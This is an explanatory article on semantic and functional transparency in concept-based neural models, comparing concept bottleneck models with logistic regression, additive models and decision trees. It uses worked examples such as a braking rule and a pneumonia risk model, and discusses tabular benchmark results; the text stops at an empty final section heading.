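# Semantic and Functional Transparency in Concept-Based Neural Models

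## What semantic and functional transparency mean

A neural network that classifies images computes its answer from pixels using millions of learned numbers, and a person who inspects those numbers learns very little about why the network gave a particular answer. Concept-based neural models are designed to be easier to understand. They first assign values to a list of named properties of the input, called concepts, such as "striped chest" for a photograph of a bird, and then compute an answer from those values. Ideally, a person can compare the concept values with the photograph, correct the wrong ones and see how they lead to the answer.

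This requires both semantic and functional transparency. A model has *semantic transparency* if its concepts mean what the user takes their names to mean. It has *functional transparency* if the user can follow, and so predict, how the model gets from the concepts to the answer, including what the parameters of that step do. Pietro Barbiero, a researcher at IBM, and a changing group of co-authors drew the distinction in these terms in 2025. Most of the formal work on it comes from that group, and other researchers have used some of the same words differently.

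### The parts of a concept-based model

A concept-based model consists of two functions. The *concept encoder*, g, is a neural network that takes the raw input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a value for each concept. The *task predictor*, f, takes the concept values and returns the answer, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). If f receives only the predicted concepts, the model is a *concept bottleneck model*, a design Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The encoder is usually large and opaque, while the task predictor is usually small, often a single layer of weights.

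Consider a program that controls the brakes of a car at a junction. Its encoder takes the camera image and assigns values to three concepts: "ambulance approaching", "green light" and "pedestrian crossing". Its task predictor computes

score = 1 + 2 × ambulance − 2 × green light + 2 × pedestrian,

and the car brakes if the score is above zero. The numbers are invented, but the set-up adapts one that Barbiero, Marra and colleagues used in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025), where the ambulance also had a weight of 2. With each concept at 0 or 1 there are eight possible cases:

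| Ambulance approaching | Green light | Pedestrian crossing | Score | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |

The car drives on only when the light is green and there is no ambulance or pedestrian. An engineer could therefore replace the weighted sum with the logical rule "brake if the light is not green, or an ambulance is approaching, or a pedestrian is crossing" without changing any answer in the table. This rule is an example of a *symbolic layer*, a task predictor that applies explicit rules or a known formula to the concept values.

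Encoders rarely output exactly 0 or 1. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) treats a concept as a set of objects and has the encoder return the probability that the input belongs to the set; an object might be red with probability 0.9. A concept is *soft* if the model passes on this probability unchanged and *hard* if the model first rounds it to 0 or 1. Rounding can change the answer. Suppose the encoder gives 0.4 for the ambulance, 0.9 for the green light and 0.1 for the pedestrian. The soft score is 1 + 0.8 − 1.8 + 0.2 = 0.2, and the car brakes. Rounding gives 0, 1 and 0, so the score is −1 and the car drives on. Soft concepts preserve the encoder's uncertainty, which seems useful here. But the table of eight cases no longer lists every input the task predictor may receive, and the fractions can carry *leakage*, information about the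 answer that is not part of what the concepts mean.

Because the concepts lie between the input and the answer, a person can overwrite one and let the model recompute the answer, which is called a *concept intervention*. If fog hides a pedestrian at a green light and the encoder returns 0, a passenger who can see the pedestrian can set the value to 1. The score then rises from −1 to 1, and the car brakes. People also intervene to measure how much a concept matters, by setting it to a constant and observing the answer. In an example from *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, a Cambridge lecture with the same title as the paper, Barbiero (2025) sets the light to red, which gives "brake" an expected value of 1, and then to green, which gives 0.2, an effect of −0.8. Setting an irrelevant concept, "cowboy", to either value leaves the expected value at 0.5. Barbiero also warns that correcting a concept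 doesn't change the answer if the task predictor gives that concept a weight of zero.

### Meaning and mechanism

Barbiero and colleagues introduced the two transparencies in their February 2025 paper, objecting that earlier formal work had looked mainly at the variables in a model and much less at the functions between them. In their example, one variable follows a normal distribution around the value of another, with spread σ. A user may know what both variables stand for and still not know what would happen if someone changed σ, or replaced the constant 2π in the formula with 3π. (With 3π, the probabilities would add up to about 0.82 instead of one.) They argue that a model is fully interpretable only if the user's expectations also hold up under such changes. They therefore separate the data variables, V, from the parameters, θ. Semantic transparency means that a certain test succeeds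 for V, and functional transparency means that it succeeds for θ. The August 2025 paper keeps this definition and applies it to the step from concepts to answer.

The braking model illustrates the demand on parameters. If the ambulance's weight is lowered from 2 to 0.5, a person who understands the task predictor can tell without running it that only one row of the table changes: the car now drives on when an ambulance approaches at a green light and nobody is crossing.

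Even this group describes functional transparency in slightly different ways. The February paper's ingredients for a good design include a function of low complexity, such as a linear one, with interpretable parameters. In the lecture, Barbiero calls a model functionally opaque if its table of cases is unknown or too large to reconstruct. The difference hardly matters for small models, but it does for a linear function of ten thousand concepts, which has a simple form but a table too large to reconstruct and more weights than anyone can keep in mind.

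The lecture considers whether either kind of transparency provides the other. If each concept matches its name, a user could in theory recover the task predictor by trying every combination of concept values, but n binary concepts have 2^n combinations, so in practice this works only for small n. For the other direction, the lecture uses a hypothetical fixed braking rule, NOT C1 OR C2, applied to two concepts that a network has learned without labels, to raise the question of whether anyone can prove the rule safe. If C1 is the green light and C2 the ambulance, the car brakes for every ambulance and whenever the light is not green. If the network has learned them the other way round, the rule is just as easy to read, but the car drives on only when an ambulance approaches and the light is not green.

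Correct answers also do not show that the concepts have the right meanings. In the braking model, the ambulance and the pedestrian have the same weight, so an encoder that mixed them up would not change any answer, but a log of why the car braked would be wrong. This is a simple example of a *reasoning shortcut*, in which a model assigns the wrong meanings to concepts but still gives the right answers.

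### Inference equivariance

Both definitions rest on a test called *inference equivariance*, which Barbiero and colleagues compare to the Turing test. They propose checking whether a user who interacts with a system can accurately forecast its outputs, rather than trying to define understanding. In their example, Donald Duck has lost the manual for a thermostat that has a wheel with eight positions and a display that runs from 0 to 10. With the wheel at 6, the display shows 1 and he sweats; with the wheel at 4, it shows 2 and he is comfortable. From such trials he works out that the wheel positions stand for high or medium heat and that a reading of 2 stands for comfort. He can then make a forecast in two ways. He can let the thermostat run and translate the reading, or he can translate the wheel position into heat and reason from there. If the two methods always give the same result, he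 understands the thermostat well enough to use it, although he knows nothing about its electronics.

In the notation of *Foundations*, m is the model's function, h is the user's own way of reasoning, and τ is a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The function m is interpretable to that user if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

On the left, the model computes an answer and the user translates it, while on the right, the user translates the input and does the reasoning. For the braking model, the user translates the values 0, 1, 0 into "no ambulance, green light, no pedestrian" and concludes that the car will drive on. The task predictor's output, once translated, must agree with this conclusion, and the two must also agree for the other seven combinations of values. To test functional transparency, one also varies the model's parameters, for example by changing a weight,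 and tells the user about the change. The user's conclusion must still match the translated output.

Here h is the user's prediction of what the model will do, not the user's opinion about the right answer. A car that brakes for every mailbox can therefore satisfy the equation, provided the user knows that it does this.

Barbiero and colleagues regard interpretability as a matter of degree, and they call a function partially interpretable if the two routes agree only for some inputs. They also use the test to criticise explanations that people add to a finished network, such as a simpler surrogate model fitted to imitate it. The equation then has to hold both between the network and the surrogate and between the surrogate and the user.

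### The cost of checking every case

Agreement on a sample of inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest, so a complete check has to test every possible input. Three binary concepts give 2^3 = 8 cases, while a 10 × 10 image of black or white pixels gives 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. *Foundations* mistakenly puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10^80. It would take 266 such pixels to exceed that number. Checking every 10 × 10 image is still impractical, since it would take some 40 trillion years at a billion checks per second.

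Concepts can reduce the number of steps. According to a theorem in the same paper, a user can verify inference equivariance for an input with D features in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if there is a set of K concepts, with K smaller than D, that meets the following conditions.

- The concepts are *lossless*. They carry about as much information about the answer as the raw input does: I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X), where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.
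- The answer is *conditionally interpretable* given the concepts. To someone who already knows the concept values, no feature of the raw input reveals anything more about the answer: I(Y; X_j | C) = 0 for every feature X_j outside the concepts.
- The translation is *sound*. An object that satisfies a term in the model's vocabulary also satisfies the term's translation, so "red" may become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum".

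The proof uses conditional interpretability to let the user ignore the pixels, and soundness to let the user interpret each concept separately. This leaves only the table of concept combinations, which has at most 2^K rows, and 2^K < exp(K) < exp(D). For the converse, Barbiero and colleagues drop the conditions one at a time. If K is at least as large as D, the table is no smaller than before. If the answer also depends on the pixels, the table has to cover both pixels and concepts, and grows to the order of exp(K + D).

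The size of this reduction depends heavily on K. Three binary concepts give only eight cases, but 100 give exactly as many as the 100-pixel image. The count of 2^K also assumes that each concept has two values. A soft concept can take any value between 0 and 1, so no finite table can list every case.

The "only if" half of the theorem looks too strong, because it counts the rows of a table, and a user may have a more compact description of the predictor. Someone who knows that the braking predictor is a weighted sum, and who can see its score, needs only four trials. The score is 1 with no concept present, and 3, −1 and 3 with each concept present alone, which determines all four numbers in the sum. Knowing the form of f can therefore help the user as much as having few concepts. The paper makes a similar point about design, recommending task predictors built from small pieces with few inputs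 each. The February paper gives a psychological reason for keeping the number of inputs small, citing George Miller's old estimate that people can handle about seven variables at a time, plus or minus two.

Losslessness is the condition most likely to fail in practice. The authors note that constructing a lossless set of concepts "is not trivial". If the list omits something the task requires, the model either loses accuracy or has to get the missing information some other way.

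### From one test to three premises

Inference equivariance does not by itself exclude any model. If τ leaves everything unchanged and h is an exact copy of the network, the two routes agree for every input, and the network is interpretable to any user who can run it in their head. Barbiero and colleagues list this as a consequence of their definition: "In principle, any function is interpretable." They add that interpretability is relative to a user, and that not every user can easily understand every interpretable function. That seems right, but it means that any distinction between models has to come from the description of the user. Unless that description specifies what h may be, the definition does not separate a sum of three terms from a network with a billion weights.

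The group's next papers supply such limits. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) describe the user by the class of mental models the user can form, such as linear models only. They conclude that being able to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)" for interpretability. The model should also retain only the information the task needs, its variables should mean what the user means by them, and its function should belong to the class the user can reason about.

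In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (June 2026), Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues reorganised the theory around a "bounded formal user", someone with a fixed vocabulary, a way of assigning values to its words, and limited time or computing power. They hold that a model is interpretable to such a user on three premises.

*Concept alignment* requires the model's concepts to mean what the user takes them to mean. The formal definition constrains only the order of scores. Whenever a change to an object raises the user's score for a concept, it must also raise the model's score, by any amount. Enlarging an apple, for example, must raise the model's value for "size". An encoder that gives 0.3 wherever another gives 0.6 preserves the order equally well, though a task predictor that adds up soft values could give different answers for the two encoders.

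*Concept-prediction dependency* requires that "fixing the concepts should fix the model output". A change to the input that doesn't affect any concept value must not change the output. For example, repainting the buildings behind the junction should not affect whether the car brakes.

*Hypothesis space alignment* requires the model to map concepts to an answer using a function the user can work with in the time available. A rule with a thousand conditions may be well defined, but no person can use it. The paper describes each permitted class of functions by an operation that leaves its members unchanged. For linear functions, the operation is averaging f(c + δ) and f(c − δ). The mean equals f(c) if f is linear, but exceeds f(c) by δ² if f(c) = c².

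Concept alignment corresponds roughly to semantic transparency, and hypothesis space alignment to functional transparency. Dependency has no counterpart in the two-way distinction, yet it can fail while the other two hold. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model that uses one straight line for red apples and another for green ones, although colour is not among its concepts. For any fixed colour the function is linear, so the user can understand it, and the concepts can still mean exactly what their labels indicate. But two apples with identical concept values can get different answers, and the user has no concept that explains the difference.

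The braking model can fail in the same way if the ambulance concept has a weight of 2 by day and 0.5 by night, and the model has no concept for darkness. When an ambulance approaches at a green light and nobody is crossing, the score is 1 at noon and the car brakes, but at midnight the score is −0.5 and the car drives on. A user who understands all three concepts and has memorized the daytime formula would wrongly predict that the car will brake at midnight.

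In the earlier papers, this condition was a background assumption. Conditional interpretability in the theorem is much the same condition, and a strict concept bottleneck model satisfies it by construction, because its task predictor receives only the concepts. There is good reason to keep dependency separate from functional transparency, because real designs violate it while keeping the function simple, although one could perhaps combine the two, since nobody can forecast a function with a hidden input. Self-explaining neural networks, which compute a new set of linear weights for each input, meet hypothesis space alignment but fail dependency in the June 2026 paper's own comparison. The original braking example in the February 2025 paper also has input-specific weights, since the network generates them from the image along with the concepts. A user can follow any single decision after seeing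 its weights, but cannot forecast the next one from the concepts alone. *Foundations* already conceded that such weights make a model's behaviour on new data unpredictable. Other designs add a *side channel*, a route by which information reaches the answer without passing through the named concepts.

The authors acknowledge that it is an open question whether the three premises are sufficient. Whether a model meets a given set of premises is a formal question that can be settled by calculation, without user studies. But they think user studies could refute the claim that people can correctly predict a model's behaviour on new inputs.

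### Other vocabularies, and causes in the world

Lipton (2018) drew related distinctions earlier, arguing that interpretability was an umbrella term for several aims, including *simulatability* and *decomposability*. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation, and decomposable if each of its parts makes sense to a person. Barbiero and colleagues say that hypothesis space alignment captures both. This fits simulatability well, but decomposability also requires each input to be intelligible on its own, and in that respect it is closer to semantic transparency.

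The phrase "functional transparency" has an earlier and different use in the philosophy of science. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency in a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing how the code ran on a particular occasion, with its actual hardware and data. One of her examples is a climate model that has accumulated years of local fixes with no theoretical motivation, so that even competent programmers can no longer say exactly which algorithm it implements. Creel's functional transparency requires knowledge of "the algorithmic functioning of the whole", which in a concept-based model includes the encoder. Because the encoder normally remains opaque, the braking program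 could be functionally transparent in Barbiero's sense but not in Creel's.

In Barbiero's lecture, *semantic opacity* means that a model's internal representations do not match human concepts. *Causal opacity* means that users cannot tell which quantities in the model's inference drive which others. The lecture distinguishes this from *causal reliability*, which is about whether the inference follows cause and effect in the world. For example, one model might infer "accelerate" from "hit gas", and another might infer "hit gas" from "accelerate". Only the first follows the order of events in a real car, but a user may understand the inference of both equally well.

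A person can follow a model's inference completely without learning what causes what. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* that the standard bottleneck treats every concept as a direct cause of the answer, whatever the real relations are, and that its weights reflect correlations in the training data. Their example is a model that predicts lung cancer from the concepts "smoker" and "cough". Even if both concepts match their names and the formula is a sum that anyone can check, a reader could still wrongly conclude that coughing less lowers a patient's risk of cancer.

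## Logistic regression, additive models and decision trees

The lung cancer model is a weighted sum of named inputs. People used weighted sums for prediction long before anyone placed one on top of a neural network, mostly on tables where each row describes a person or an event and each column has a name, such as "age" or "blood pressure". Logistic regression, additive models and decision trees are the best-known readable models for such data. Each is a task predictor that uses the columns directly, without a concept encoder, so these models show what functional transparency looks like when the concepts are supplied in advance.

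### Logistic regression

Logistic regression estimates the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome with the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ.

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the *odds*. A probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. The inputs' contributions add on the logarithmic scale, so they multiply on the scale of odds. Raising xᵢ by one unit multiplies the odds by exp(βᵢ), whatever the values of the other inputs. Statisticians call this factor the odds ratio. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, since exp(0.7) ≈ 2.01.

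Suppose a hospital estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of death as follows, with invented numbers and with each input equal to 0 or 1:

log-odds = −3 + 0.7 × low blood pressure + 1.1 × cancer.

A patient with both cancer and low blood pressure has log-odds of −1.2, which means odds of 0.30 and a probability of about 23%. A doctor can check this with a pocket calculator. Low blood pressure raises the risk from 13% to 23% for patients with cancer, and from 4.7% to 9.1% for those without. The same coefficient therefore adds about ten percentage points in the first group and four in the second. Reading an odds ratio of 2 as "twice as likely to die" is approximately correct when the risk is low, but a patient who starts at 50% only goes up to 67%.

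A person needs only the three numbers in the formula and the rule for combining them to understand the whole model. They can also easily predict the effect of changing a number. Lowering the coefficient of low blood pressure from 0.7 to 0.2 cuts the odds by 39% for every patient with low blood pressure and leaves everyone else's odds unchanged. They do have to check the units, since a coefficient of 0.07 per year of age describes the same effect as 0.7 per decade.

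Individual coefficients are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. Suppose a nurse measures blood pressure twice, a few minutes apart, and the hospital enters both readings as columns. If the two columns always agree, the coefficients 0.7 and 0 give every patient exactly the same risk as 0.35 and 0.35, or as 2.7 and −2, so the data cannot determine which pair is right. Yet a reader who interprets each coefficient in the last pair separately would conclude that a low second reading cuts the odds of death by 86%, since exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. In real data the readings will differ for a few patients, and the fitted coefficients will depend heavily on those patients.

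The model is still functionally transparent as Barbiero and colleagues define it, because a user who knows the coefficients 2.7 and −2 can forecast every output, including the output after someone changes a coefficient. But these coefficients don't translate into statements about patients, because "raise the second reading and hold the first one fixed" describes almost nobody. A common remedy is the lasso, a version of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to zero. When two columns are nearly identical, it tends to keep one, though which one may be a matter of luck. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 16 readable methods and found that the lasso used fewer terms than ordinary linear regression, with no significant difference in accuracy.

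### Additive models

A straight line is often the wrong shape for an effect. The risk of dying from pneumonia might stay flat until 65 and then climb steeply. A *generalized additive model* allows for this by replacing each product βᵢxᵢ with a function fᵢ, called a *shape function*, that can bend:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ).

Here g is the scale on which the terms add up, usually the log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line. To follow one prediction, a person finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis of each plot, reads off the height of the curve and adds the heights. Understanding the whole model requires looking at m plots instead of m coefficients. The odds ratio between ages 80 and 60 is still easy to compute as exp(f(80) − f(60)), but no single number summarizes the effect of age.

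Several methods produce such curves. Neural additive models train a separate small network for each column. Explainable boosting machines build each curve from many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. A curve from either method may depend on thousands of fitted numbers, but users don't need to read them because they can plot any function of one input. This stretches the definition of functional transparency somewhat, since users understand the parameters only if the heights of the curve count as the parameters. They can predict the effect of lowering the curve for age by 0.5 at every point above 80, but not the effect of changing one weight inside the network for age. The gain from using networks also seems small. In the experiments of *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), neural additive models did only marginally better than classical additive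 models, and on some datasets they did worse.

The main limitation of an additive model is that the effect of one input cannot depend on another. For example, one would expect hourly bicycle rentals to peak at commuting times on working days, but to form a broad hump in the afternoon at weekends. An additive model has only one curve for the hour, which it can shift up or down for weekends but cannot reshape. The usual solution is to add functions of two inputs, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which can be drawn as heat maps.

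Koike (2026), in *BAM*, measured how much pair terms matter on a bicycle rental dataset with 13 columns. Linear regression had a typical error of 141.9 rentals. An explainable boosting machine had an error of 99.8 without pair terms and 49.4 with them. The better of two black boxes, a neural network and the boosted-tree package XGBoost, had an error of 40.6. So on this dataset, adding pair terms closed most of the gap between the explainable boosting machine and the better black box.

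They also make the model much harder to read. Koike used the software's default setting, which allows five pair terms per column, so the model could have up to 65 heat maps on top of its 13 curves. Once there is a heat map for hour and working day, the curve for the hour no longer shows the full effect of changing the hour. To see that effect, one has to add the curve and every heat map that involves the hour. How the effect is divided between the curve and the heat maps is also partly arbitrary. One can add any function of the hour to the curve and subtract it from a heat map without changing any prediction, so the software has to adopt some convention.

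Additive models without pair terms have a related problem. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), additive models with similar accuracy can have noticeably different curves, for example when predicting bicycle demand. A bump in one of these curves may therefore reflect the choice of method or settings more than cyclists' behavior.

Koike objects that the curves and heat maps are often too jagged for anyone to interpret or to check against what experts know, even though the models count as "glass-box" models. The proposed alternative restricts each term to a single smooth hill or valley over two columns. With 15 such terms the error on the bicycle data was 66.0, well below that of the additive models without pairs but clearly above the 49.4 of the boosting machine with pairs. A smaller version with three terms predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and for one passenger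 the sum is

−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 ≈ −1.92.

This total corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of the total comes from the term −2.012, which belongs to a valley centred on older passengers in third class. A reader can take in this whole model at a glance, but can hardly do so with 13 curves and 65 heat maps.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Caruana and colleagues published the best-known additive model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), to predict which pneumonia patients would die. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes it as having 56 components, each of which adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of death. Some are pair terms, such as a heat map for age and cancer. In another component, a history of asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying, which is surprising because asthma is a disease of the airways.

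*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) explains that this is probably because pneumonia patients with a history of asthma tend to receive earlier and more intensive care. The invented figures below show how such care can reverse the apparent effect of asthma.

| | Share given intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 6% | 20% | 7.4% |
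| No asthma | 20% | 5% | 15% | 13.0% |

Patients with asthma die more often than other patients at either level of care, but less often overall because nearly all of them get the better care. A logistic regression with asthma as its only input would give it a coefficient of about −0.63, which nearly halves the odds of death. Adding a column for the level of care would make the coefficient positive. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* predicts that the real model would probably also show asthma by itself raising the risk if it were retrained with a missing feature that is highly correlated with asthma. Leaving out a correlated column can thus mislead a reader as badly as including one that is nearly a copy.

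The model described its data correctly, since asthmatic patients in such records do die less often. An administrator can use its predictions unchanged to forecast deaths under current practice. But a hospital that used them to decide whom to send home would deny asthmatic patients the care that kept their risk low.

This case is largely a success for readable models, since the same pattern inside a black box could have gone unnoticed. But even though the name "asthma" was clear and the plot was easy to read, a reader who took the plot as a guide to what asthma does to people would have been mistaken. Readers could recognize the problem because of their own medical knowledge. Confounding is harder to notice when the result is plausible. If cancer patients also receive different care, the height of the cancer term is off too, but readers are unlikely to question it because it points in the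 expected direction.

*Interpretability, Then What?* also presents a tool for editing additive models by hand and applies it to a model for the same task. In that model, the predicted likelihood of death jumped by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87, and the researchers replaced the stretch from 81 to 87 with a straight line. They also raised the asthma term to average risk, which they call a conservative edit because one could argue that the true risk is above average.

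Edits of this kind illustrate functional transparency well, because the person making one knows in advance whose score will change and by how much. They are less reliable for fixing the underlying problem. If the table also has a column for inhaler prescriptions, for example, part of the misleading pattern may remain there after someone corrects the asthma term.

### Decision trees

A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of questions, each about one column. The first question might be whether the patient's blood pressure is low, the next whether the patient is over 71, and so on until a *leaf*, which holds the prediction. The software that builds the tree usually picks one question at a time, the one that best separates the outcomes among the patients who have reached that point. A prediction is easy to follow because, in a tree of depth 10, a person answers at most ten questions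 and does no arithmetic.

A whole tree is harder to understand than a single path through it. Each question splits a branch in two, so a tree of depth 10 can have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves and 1,023 questions, which is equivalent to 1,024 rules with ten conditions each. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that anyone can trace a decision from root to leaf, but that trees become large and cumbersome when there are many features. Age may appear in dozens of places, with a different threshold in each. It is easy to find out what would happen to one patient who was ten years older, but there may be no short description of what age does in general, which an additive model shows in a single plot. The effect of changing a threshold also depends on its position, since a change near a leaf affects a handful of patients, while a change at the root sends people into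 a different half of the tree.

Decision trees represent interactions easily. "It is a working day, and it is rush hour" takes two questions and three leaves. Sums are harder to represent, because each question tests only one column. A logistic regression on ten yes-or-no inputs has 11 parameters, but if every combination of inputs gives a different risk, a tree needs 1,024 leaves to reproduce it exactly. Which kind of model is more readable therefore depends on the problem.

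People keep trees readable by keeping them small. Billa and colleagues limited ordinary trees to a depth of six, which allows at most 64 leaves. They also tested a method that searches for provably optimal small trees rather than choosing one question at a time. It produced considerably smaller trees with slightly lower accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long to train. In Lipton's terms, they class small trees as simulatable, and linear and additive models as decomposable. That seems a fair summary of their strengths, although a logistic regression with three inputs is surely simulatable too.

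### Where the meaning comes from

So far every input has been something a doctor or a cyclist would recognise. Suppose instead that someone fits a logistic regression to photographs of birds, with the brightness of each pixel as an input. A 100 × 100 image gives 10,000 coefficients. If the pixel in row 37, column 52 has a coefficient of 0.7, the coefficient has the same meaning as before, so the odds that the photograph shows a woodpecker double when this pixel goes from black to white. But the pixel may fall on a wing in one photograph and on the sky in the next, and nobody knows how its brightness should affect those odds. Drawing a curve for the pixel, or splitting a tree on whether it is brighter than 0.3, doesn't help, because the model is still easy to read but its inputs don't stand for anything we recognise.

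"Brightness at row 37, column 52" is a clear name for a feature, but people don't use that feature to think about birds. None of the three models can turn pixels into a concept like "striped chest", because they use only the features chosen by whoever prepared the data. One can apply the same functions to concepts that a network has predicted, but then the meaning of those concepts depends on the network.

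In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues compare several dozen methods on their three premises (concept alignment, concept-prediction dependency and hypothesis space alignment). Logistic regression, decision trees and neural additive models fail all three. A standard concept bottleneck model gets partial credit for the first, since its training encourages concept alignment, and full credit for the other two. They argue that the classical models assume the inputs are already concepts the user shares. This assumption, they write, "rarely holds in practice", and it fails by default for images and text. The other two premises refer to concepts, so they fail with the first. If the inputs aren't concepts, it is of little use to know that the output depends only on them, or that the formula is short. Barbiero and colleagues do credit trees with the ability to represent any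 function, but they note that this requires trees too deep for a person to inspect.

This is hard to dispute for pixels but not obviously right for a hospital table, where one can check the premises one at a time. Concept alignment holds trivially if the concept is age and the model's score for it is an accurate age column. Dependency holds for any function that receives only the columns.

The remaining requirement is that the user can work with the function. The log-odds of a logistic regression are linear and pass the paper's test for linear functions, although the probabilities don't. A tree assigns a constant to each region, and the paper lists such functions among the families a user might find tractable. In an additive model without pair terms, going from age 60 to age 80 shifts the score by the same amount for everyone, and people can plausibly reason with that. The requirement still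 excludes a tree with 1,024 leaves, and probably a model with 65 heat maps.

On tabular data with well-defined columns, small versions of all three models seem to satisfy all three premises. The table's key defines a cross as "not considered", so the crosses are not exactly mistakes. Barbiero and colleagues grade what a method guarantees for any input, and the classical models guarantee nothing about meaning. But the table would be misleading as advice on which model to use. The same logistic regression gets two ticks as the last layer of a bottleneck model and none when applied to a patient's recorded age, although a recorded age is surely more trustworthy than a network's prediction of a concept.

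Even simple tables can have columns that are easy to misread. One term in Koike's Titanic model peaks for women whose "sibsp" value is 0, and Koike describes it as a bonus for single women. But the column counts both siblings and spouses on board, so it can be 0 for a married woman whose husband stayed at home and 1 for an unmarried woman travelling with her sister. Similarly, a column for asthma usually indicates a recorded diagnosis, which is not quite the same as having the disease. Semantic transparency can therefore fail even in a model with three terms and no neural network, though a reader can easily discover such failures by looking up the column's definition.

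### Accuracy on tabular data

Some researchers have held that readable models predict roughly as well as black boxes on tabular data, which would leave little reason to use a black box there. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data.

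More recent evidence comes from *TabArena*, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51. They excluded data from images and similar sources, so one might expect the columns to mean something. They rank methods by Elo rating, as in chess. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning on 91% of datasets, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

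*TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. The last column of the extract below gives improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the listed method's, averaged over datasets. Each entry except Kumo-Tabular is the tuned version that combines several models.

| Method | Type | Elo rating | How much lower the best error is |
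|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | many trees | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear or logistic regression | linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

Based on the Elo ratings, LightGBM would be expected to beat the explainable boosting machine on about 71% of datasets, but these ratings depend only on which model wins, not by how much. Their errors differ by only a few percentage points, and the additive model does better than a random forest, which isn't readable. The claim that readable models lose little accuracy therefore still looks reasonable when a good additive model is compared with boosted trees. It looks much weaker for linear models.

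The explainable boosting machine also looks weaker against the new leaders. *Foundation models* for tables are networks trained in advance on many tables, which can then make predictions for a new table without further training. In 2025 Erickson and colleagues found that they excelled mainly on small datasets. By October 2026 they held all the top places on the full benchmark, and the ratings imply that Kumo-Tabular would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 98% of datasets. Choosing a readable model now means giving up more predictive performance than before, because black-box models have improved.

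The readable entries are also slightly less readable than their names suggest. By default, Erickson and colleagues train eight copies of a model on different parts of the data and average their predictions. Averaging eight linear formulas for a quantity gives another linear formula, but averaging the probabilities from eight logistic regressions generally does not give a logistic regression, so the score is for a slightly more complicated model than the one a person would read.

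Linear models are much more competitive at classification than at predicting quantities. *TabAbax* also reports results on BeyondArena, a suite of 142 datasets on which XGBoost with default settings has a rating of 1,000. The best linear entry is rated 949 for classification but only 793 for predicting quantities. Billa and colleagues found a similar contrast on 216 other datasets, although they compared readable methods only with one another. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines ranked first, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and linear models came near the bottom. For yes-or-no classification, the boosting machine had a slight lead, but most of the other methods had no stable order, and the features of a dataset hardly helped to predict which method would win. When the test data differed from the training data, decision trees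 lost ground at predicting quantities, while the lasso held up relatively well.

TabArena has no entry for single decision trees. *XNNTab* (2025) compares them with other methods on seven classification datasets, using the macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each class equal weight. The single tree came within 0.05 of XGBoost on four of the seven. On its worst dataset it scored 0.448, while XGBoost scored 0.638. Logistic regression varied even more. On one dataset it scored 0.701, above both a random forest (0.657) and a neural network (0.693), and just below XGBoost (0.716). On another it scored 0.358, while XGBoost reached 0.974 and the single tree 0.932.

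The differences between datasets are so large that a benchmark average is a poor guide to any particular one. *General Pitfalls* recommends starting with linear models and trees, then moving on to additive models, and measuring at each step how much accuracy the extra complexity adds. On the dataset where logistic regression scored 0.358, this procedure would quickly show that the linear model is inadequate and that a single tree recovers most of the difference.

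## Simple predictors placed on learned concepts: the bird classifier

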